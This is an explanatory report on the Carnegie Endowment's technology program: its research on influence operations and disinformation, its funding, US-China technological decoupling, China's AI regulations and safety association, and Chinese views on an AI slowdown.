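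Most of these studies relied on what outsiders could see. To learn whether an operation had changed anyone's behavior, researchers would need the platforms' internal records. The Partnership met with academics and companies in the first half of 2020 to find out why researchers so rarely got these records. Privacy law, trade secrets and mistrust were part of the reason. Universities were also at fault, because they give more credit for work that advances a theory than for the descriptive studies that companies and civil groups could use.

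To get around these obstacles, Shapiro, Thompson and Wanless (2020), in *Research Collaboration on Influence Operations Between Industry and Academia*, proposed a new research center with permanent staff, vetted researchers and a secure facility where they could combine data from several platforms. They modeled it on American institutes, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, that do research for the federal government under long contracts. These institutes are not allowed to compete for commercial work in their fields, so weapons makers trust them with secrets. Shapiro, Nedashkovskaya and Oledan (2020), in *Collaborative Models for Understanding Influence Operations*, had already drawn lessons from defense research.

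Social media companies would be a primary source of money. Shapiro and colleagues suggested several safeguards:

- The companies' contributions would go into a common budget, so that no company paid for a particular study.
- Contracts would limit what funders could do to influence publication.
- Reviewers would work at arm's length from the companies.
- Companies could check reports for sensitive data and comment on findings, and the center would print the comments with a reply.

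The comparison with defense research is weak in one respect, because the government pays for the institute that receives a weapons maker's secrets, while here the companies under study would supply both the data and much of the money. A company that disliked a finding could withdraw either. Shapiro and colleagues recognized part of this problem and wanted foundations and governments to contribute as well.

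The Partnership later worked on what platforms should have to report, because researchers cannot ask for data if they do not know what a company holds. It drafted a framework for "operational reporting" by online services and examined how such reporting might work under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation. It also wanted rules on who may receive data and for what purposes. These proposals gave regulators a larger role than the 2020 plan, which had depended on companies choosing to take part.

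### Which countermeasures work

By 2024 there was enough research for a rough scorecard. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, assessed ten kinds of countermeasure. Dean Jackson had managed the Partnership's guild of investigators before becoming a consultant. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively*, rated each one on how much researchers knew about it, how effective it seemed and how easily it could reach large numbers of people:

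| Countermeasure | Knowledge | Effectiveness | Ease of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting local journalism | Modest | Significant | Difficult |
| Media literacy education | Significant | Significant | Difficult |
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labeling social media content | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Counter-messaging | Modest | Modest | Difficult |
| Cybersecurity for elections and campaigns | Modest | Modest | Modest |
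| Sanctions, indictments and cyber operations | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Limiting data collection and targeted ads | Modest | Limited | Difficult |
| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

None of the ten measures was all of well studied, very effective and easy to expand. Media literacy came closest, but teaching a whole population takes years and a lot of money. Fact-checking had the most research behind it. It can correct a specific false belief, but voters who learn that a politician lied may still support that politician. Changing recommendation algorithms looked powerful, but no independent researcher had tested it directly, and platforms profit from the engagement that their current algorithms encourage. Bateman and Jackson advised governments to spread their efforts over several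 measures and adjust as evidence came in.

Two of the ratings bear on Carnegie's earlier work. Bateman and Jackson thought that removals of fake accounts, the subject of the Disinfodex database, might be getting more attention than they deserved, because a few studies suggested that such networks spread disinformation poorly. They also found little evidence that sanctions, indictments or cyber operations had deterred foreign governments, and judged domestic disinformation far more influential than foreign disinformation. These findings are uncomfortable for a think tank whose expertise is mostly in dealing with other countries.

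The January 2024 guide was also cautious about generative AI, which it said might not be a "game changer" because repetition, group loyalty and trusted sources often matter more to belief than how realistic a fake looks. It also cited studies in which personalized ads had persuaded people only modestly. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but chatbots, unlike ads, can answer objections. The models have also improved enormously since then, so this forecast needs fresh testing more than the rest of the guide does.

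### From disinformation to the information environment

The Partnership gradually became the Information Environment Project, which Wanless directs. She still had her old title in July 2024, when EUvsDisinfo published an interview with her, *Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment* (2024). The interview's title sums up the reason for the new name. Wanless defines the information environment as people, the tools they use to process information, what they make with those tools, and the relationships among all of these. Someone who studies only false content sees little of this.

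The new project develops ways to assess a whole country's information system. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project*, democracies that tighten control over information without good evidence risk sliding toward authoritarianism or losing public trust. The project also kept the idea of a shared research center, now called the Institute for Research on the Information Environment. Carnegie and Princeton are designing it together, and Carnegie compares it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. A more immediate product was a network to support Ukraine's information environment during the war. The G7 endorsed the network, which brought together 48 technology companies, governments and nonprofit groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson*.

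### Who paid for the work

On its current *Technology and International Affairs* page, the Carnegie Endowment credits more than 100 years of independence with insulating its staff from "industry and government capture". The Partnership is a hard test of that claim because it took money from the companies it studied.

In 2020 the Partnership's named funders were Hewlett, Newmark's philanthropy, Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. Microsoft, Google, the Knight Foundation and the Canadian government joined later. Carnegie has not published how much each gave, so there is no way to tell whether the project could have survived without the companies. Carnegie says the Partnership was "wholly and solely responsible" for its products. The donor rules that covered Levite's cloud project applied here too, and they also barred donors from influencing the choice of participants.

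These rules address interference in a study that is under way or finished, but they do less about the choice of subject. A researcher who needs a company's data and its next grant has reason to avoid questions the company would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. People also moved between the companies and the program. Charlet left the program for Google, which later funded the disinformation work, and Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, is a nonresident scholar on the Information Environment Project.

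The best evidence in Carnegie's favor is the published work, including the vaccine studies that reflected badly on Facebook and YouTube. Bateman and Jackson also saw strong evidence that social media algorithms deepen polarization. The Special Competitive Studies Project funded their guide separately, though former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded that organization.

Outside critics have focused on the field more than on Carnegie, and from opposite directions. The disinformation researcher Joan Donovan told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Facebook used research funding as public relations and that its contracts let it read research before publication and veto it on privacy grounds. Carnegie's rule against donor approval of drafts would forbid such a clause. The journalist Matt Taibbi, in the Twitter Files' *Statement to Congress*, accused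 researchers, officials and platforms of forming a "Censorship-Industrial Complex" and criticized foundations including Newmark's and Knight, both of which funded the Partnership. Neither Donovan nor Taibbi named Carnegie's project.

Taibbi's attack helped change the conditions in which the project worked. Renée DiResta, a former Stanford researcher and one of his main targets, recalls that cooperation between platforms and researchers became "radioactive". She writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that by early 2024 X, formerly Twitter, had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks. Twitter had been one of the Partnership's first partners and funders. The listed supporters of the Information Environment Project include Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, but not X.

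## How China and AI became the program's main work

Carnegie's work on China and technology came from two departments. Researchers in the technology program moved from cyber conflict to the question of how far the United States should cut its technological ties with China. In the Asia Program, the former journalist Matt Sheehan studied how Beijing writes its rules for AI. The China AI Initiative now connects the two lines of research.

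### From hacking to decoupling

The cyber researchers had talked to Chinese officials from the start, but China was then one of several governments that Carnegie hoped would agree to a common rule. By September 2020, Carnegie was studying China as a subject in its own right. In *On Decoupling*, Bateman (2020) warned that calls to separate the United States and China obscured steep obstacles and unknown risks.

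A full study, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022), followed in April 2022. It argued that the American government was already cutting ties but had never decided what relationship it wanted to end up with. Bateman's summary, *Key Takeaways From "U.S.-China Technological 'Decoupling'"* (2022), reported that the number of Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from the United States, had quadrupled in four years. Chinese filings with the committee that reviews foreign takeovers fell by 71 percent between 2018 and 2021, while filings from other countries held steady.

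American law lets officials restrict technology on grounds as loose as "national security", and several agencies hold such powers. SenseTime and Hytera were among the Chinese technology firms Washington had targeted most, yet the restrictions on the two companies did not overlap. Bateman feared that agencies would keep adding measures, other countries would respond, and Washington would start a separation from China that it could not control.

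Bateman sorted the American debate into three camps. "Restrictionists" think that technological ties mostly help China and want to cut them drastically. "Cooperationists" think the ties mostly help America and that Washington exaggerates the threat. "Centrists", whom he joined, see drawbacks and benefits on both sides. His main reason was that nobody could yet tell how AI would change the balance, so he thought the United States should keep its options open. He wanted it to put most of its effort into "offense", meaning investment in its own research, education and supply chains. That would help American firms compete if trade continued and limit the damage if it did not. He thought "defense", meaning restrictions, should be narrow and should delay China where it was close to a lasting strategic advantage.

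The plan is demanding because officials would have to recognize such an advantage in advance and restrict little else. Bateman himself listed bureaucratic clumsiness among the obstacles. Six months later, Washington restricted sales of the advanced chips used to train large AI models. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), the effect was modest because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. This fits Bateman's warning that restrictions can be futile, though a restrictionist would reply that these were too loose.

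The Hewlett Foundation paid for the research. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded, paid for production and distribution. Schmidt also wrote the foreword, where he praised the study but disagreed with Bateman's suggestion that people might be overestimating AI's military importance.

### How China makes its AI rules

Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. His planned three-part series on China's AI rules began with *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The second part, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), covers two regulations that China finalized in 2021 and 2022. One governs the algorithms that choose what people see online. The other governs "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes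 and other AI-generated media.

Sheehan calls the method reverse engineering. He started with the finished text of a regulation, broke it into its terms and requirements, and traced each one to its origin. He looked in four places, which he pictured as layers of a funnel: real-world events, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, public debate among experts and companies, and the bureaucracies that write the final text.

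The main finding was that China's leaders had not simply dictated these rules. The party's worry about online content started the process, but academics, journalists, companies and mid-level officials then changed the result. Three cases show how:

- **The news app.** In 2016 the founder of ByteDance said that its popular app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief, because an algorithm matched readers with stories. The party's newspaper rebutted him within weeks. In 2018 regulators had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and recommendation algorithms later became the subject of their own regulation.
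- **The delivery drivers.** A magazine article in September 2020 described how delivery apps set times so short that drivers ran red lights. After a public outcry, regulators added protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.
- **The new name.** Tencent, which had large commercial plans for AI-generated media, published a report in 2020 urging people to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake". The regulators adopted the milder term. They also adopted Tencent's broad definition, so the rules covered far more than face-swapping.

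The evidence is strongest in the drivers' case, because advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article had prompted the change. The Tencent case depends mostly on timing. The term had never appeared in state media before the report, but Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters. Both regulations also came from the Cyberspace Administration of China and concerned online content. The finding may not hold for rules on catastrophic risks, which have since drawn more attention from the party's leaders.

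In February 2019, a Beijing newspaper cited a Carnegie video on how countries should tackle deepfakes. Sheehan uses this and similar cases to argue that American ideas can reach Chinese regulators informally.

In 2025 Singer and Sheehan put these regulations into a longer history. They argued that Beijing loosens its grip on AI when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong:

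| Period | China's situation | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Trying to catch up; steady growth | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident in its AI; the economy rebounds | A crackdown on technology companies; the first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shocked by ChatGPT; weak growth | Softer rules for generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek's success; the economy still weak | Faster adoption of AI; future controls uncertain |

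The clearest example comes from the third period. In April 2023 the regulator proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected in public, companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder. The theory is less useful for the present, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, because technological confidence and economic weakness now push policy in opposite directions.

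Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. More recently, he described in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* a sharp rise in fears of unemployment among the public, policy experts and, as far as he could tell, senior officials.

### The China AI Initiative

Sheehan and Scott Singer, a fellow in the technology program, co-direct the China AI Initiative, which belongs to both their programs. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, it studies Chinese AI governance, the robotics industry, and competition and engagement with the United States. It also aims to build a wider community of analysts who understand Chinese AI.

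Carnegie gives no start date for the initiative. Its website puts the initiative's label on papers from as early as July 2023, but Carnegie could have added the label later. In May 2026, an article by Singer (2026) still listed him only as a fellow in the technology program. The initiative therefore probably took its public form between then and November 2026, when new work carried its name. It seems to have had an earlier name, since some Carnegie biographies call it the "U.S.-China AI Initiative".

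Carnegie does not name a funder for the initiative either, but Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended $597,717 over two years for a project Sheehan led on international AI governance. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* dates that support to March 2022 and records another $443,732 in April 2025, also for two years. The second grant should last until about April 2027, so it probably supports some of the initiative's work.

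The researchers combine Chinese documents with fieldwork because either can mislead on its own. Documents show what a regulator published, but seldom why. For the delivery case, Sheehan talked to advisers on the rules and an engineering manager at one of the apps, who said changing the algorithm had become a top priority. That suggested the regulation had some effect, although Sheehan found signs that drivers' conditions were still grueling.

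Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*. Participants can test ideas without committing their governments. The talks are private, so outsiders have little way to judge what they achieve.

### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

In late 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the dangers of advanced AI and test new models. China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

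They found that the Chinese association was mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions. The British institute had started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, while the Chinese association seemed to have no separate budget or staff. It brought together existing universities and research centers, some of which tested models themselves. Its website was only in English, and its listed address was at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its name also varied with the audience, with "safety" coming before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

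A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 some prominent Chinese experts signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and China attended the British summit where the first institutes were announced. Chinese experts then began to want their own institute. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and the coalition spared the government from choosing among them. The coalition's leading figures included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly championed it.

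Singer and colleagues thought that these people were sincerely worried, while the government mostly wanted to be included in discussions of AI. In April 2025, the party's Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response, which they saw as a hint of the association's wider influence. But party leaders had already asked for an AI safety system in July 2024, before the association existed, so the session is weak evidence that the association changed their minds.

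Voluntary commitments were a more concrete example of ideas crossing borders. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to define levels of risk that would trigger safety measures. Only three Chinese companies signed, two of them later. A Chinese industry alliance then wrote its own commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues concluded that ideas may spread better when each country adapts them to its own interests than when diplomats try to write one set of rules. But the commitments face the same objection as cyber norms, that those who sign may not comply.

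### What China thought of an AI slowdown

In the summer of 2026 several leaders of American AI companies said that safety might require slowing AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favor of a slowdown. He also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that use the output of American models to train their own. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety.

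Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagreed. They pointed out that official critics had mostly attacked what Amodei said about China and said little about the slowdown itself. They argued that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will always answer the attack. They found that China's technology and policy experts were skeptical of the proposal but did not reject it outright. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was practical. In conversation, a few influential people said they were increasingly worried about advanced AI and interested in a slowdown as one response.

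The distinction matters to negotiators because they may be able to answer a skeptic's doubts. But the most encouraging evidence comes from private conversations that readers cannot check. Sheehan and Zhuang also did not suggest that the wider community had embraced a slowdown.

The same week, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, also warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, although the journal did not call for a slowdown. President Trump met Xi on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of the meeting added little detail. In May, Singer had urged the two governments to start talking about AI safety, but there is no evidence that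 his advice contributed to the November agreement.

### The program in late 2026

The technology program now works on AI, the information environment, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Most of its researchers work on AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* lists Anton Leicht on the politics and economics of AI, Sam Winter-Levy on its geopolitics and national security, and Teddy Tawil on its economics and geopolitics. Singer covers US and Chinese AI strategy and safety. Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi, who wrote a paper with Singer on Chinese robots, is also on the China team. Alicia Wanless leads the work on the information environment, and Lucas Fluegel studies biotechnology. Lakshmee Sharma works on digital technology and development, as does Jane Munga of the Africa Program.

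No current resident researcher is listed with cybersecurity as a main subject, though Bateman and Nelson, who both have cyber backgrounds, are listed without any subject. Two outside scholars, Edna Conway and Bob Kolasky, work on supply chains and infrastructure, which Levite had studied. Neither Levite nor Maurer is listed.

Work on AI-enabled hacking would naturally connect the program's old and new subjects. Singer and colleagues noted in a 2025 paper that the British safety institute planned from its beginning to test whether AI models could help a novice launch a cyber attack. The program once tried to restrain state hackers, so it has good reason to study this. But far more of its listed staff work on the politics of AI than on network security.

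The program now responds quickly to AI news, as the slowdown debate shows. Leicht and Singer (2026) published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* three days after Amodei's essay. They started from the premise that governments and most other institutions could not keep pace with AI. Other parts of Carnegie have also taken up the subject. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, written for the American Statecraft program after Trump gave Xi a state dinner on 24 September, Prescott (2026) warned that choosing ceremony over action on AI might prove a fatal blunder.

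Four days after the dinner, Avril Haines became Carnegie's president. Haines had been director of national intelligence under President Biden and, earlier, deputy director of the CIA. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced the appointment in June, and Haines cited "rapid technological change" among the problems facing the world. The turn to AI was already well under way by then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Carnegie Endowment discloses breach exposing contact and donor information* that a November intrusion at the company that handles Carnegie's online donations exposed information about a small portion of Carnegie's contacts.

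### How much comes from the cyber work

The decoupling study is the strongest link to the Cyber Policy Initiative. The US-China Business Council's *What does the future of US-China decoupling look like?* introduces Bateman as a fellow in that initiative. Perkovich guided the study, Arthur Nelson helped with the research, and Hewlett funded it, as it had the cyber group. Three of the nine goals Bateman examined were limiting Chinese espionage, sabotage and influence operations, all familiar subjects in the program.

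The China AI Initiative has much weaker links to the old cyber group. Sheehan came from another think tank and another Carnegie program, and his funder's interest was AI risk. Of the ten people on the initiative's team, only Nelson had a known part in the cyber group. People from the two sides did comment on each other's drafts, but that does not show a common origin. Sheehan commented on drafts of Bateman's study, and Bateman and Nelson later commented on the paper about China's safety association.

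The methods have more in common. Both groups brought experts from rival countries together in private, and Carnegie still advertises its ability to "convene rival actors". Both also looked for rules that governments or companies would have selfish reasons to follow, whether on financial data or on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment's *Major Power Tech Relations*, in an older description of the program, groups cyber threats and AI as subjects on which the program looks for best practices and incentives.

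Many other think tanks also hold private talks and appeal to self-interest. The cyber group's main product was a specific promise that it wrote and asked the G20 to adopt, while Sheehan and Singer mostly explain how Chinese policy works so that others can predict or influence it.

Funding helps explain the change in emphasis. Hewlett closed its cyber program in 2023, while Open Philanthropy had been funding Sheehan since 2022. Open Philanthropy also lists two Carnegie researchers, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Hadrien Pouget, among the fellows it supported. A funder may have encouraged the turn to AI, or only paid for work researchers already wanted to do.

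The present program's directors and its first major study of technological rivalry with China came from the cyber work. Most of the research on Chinese AI began separately from it, and Sheehan could probably have done much the same work if the Cyber Policy Initiative had never existed.
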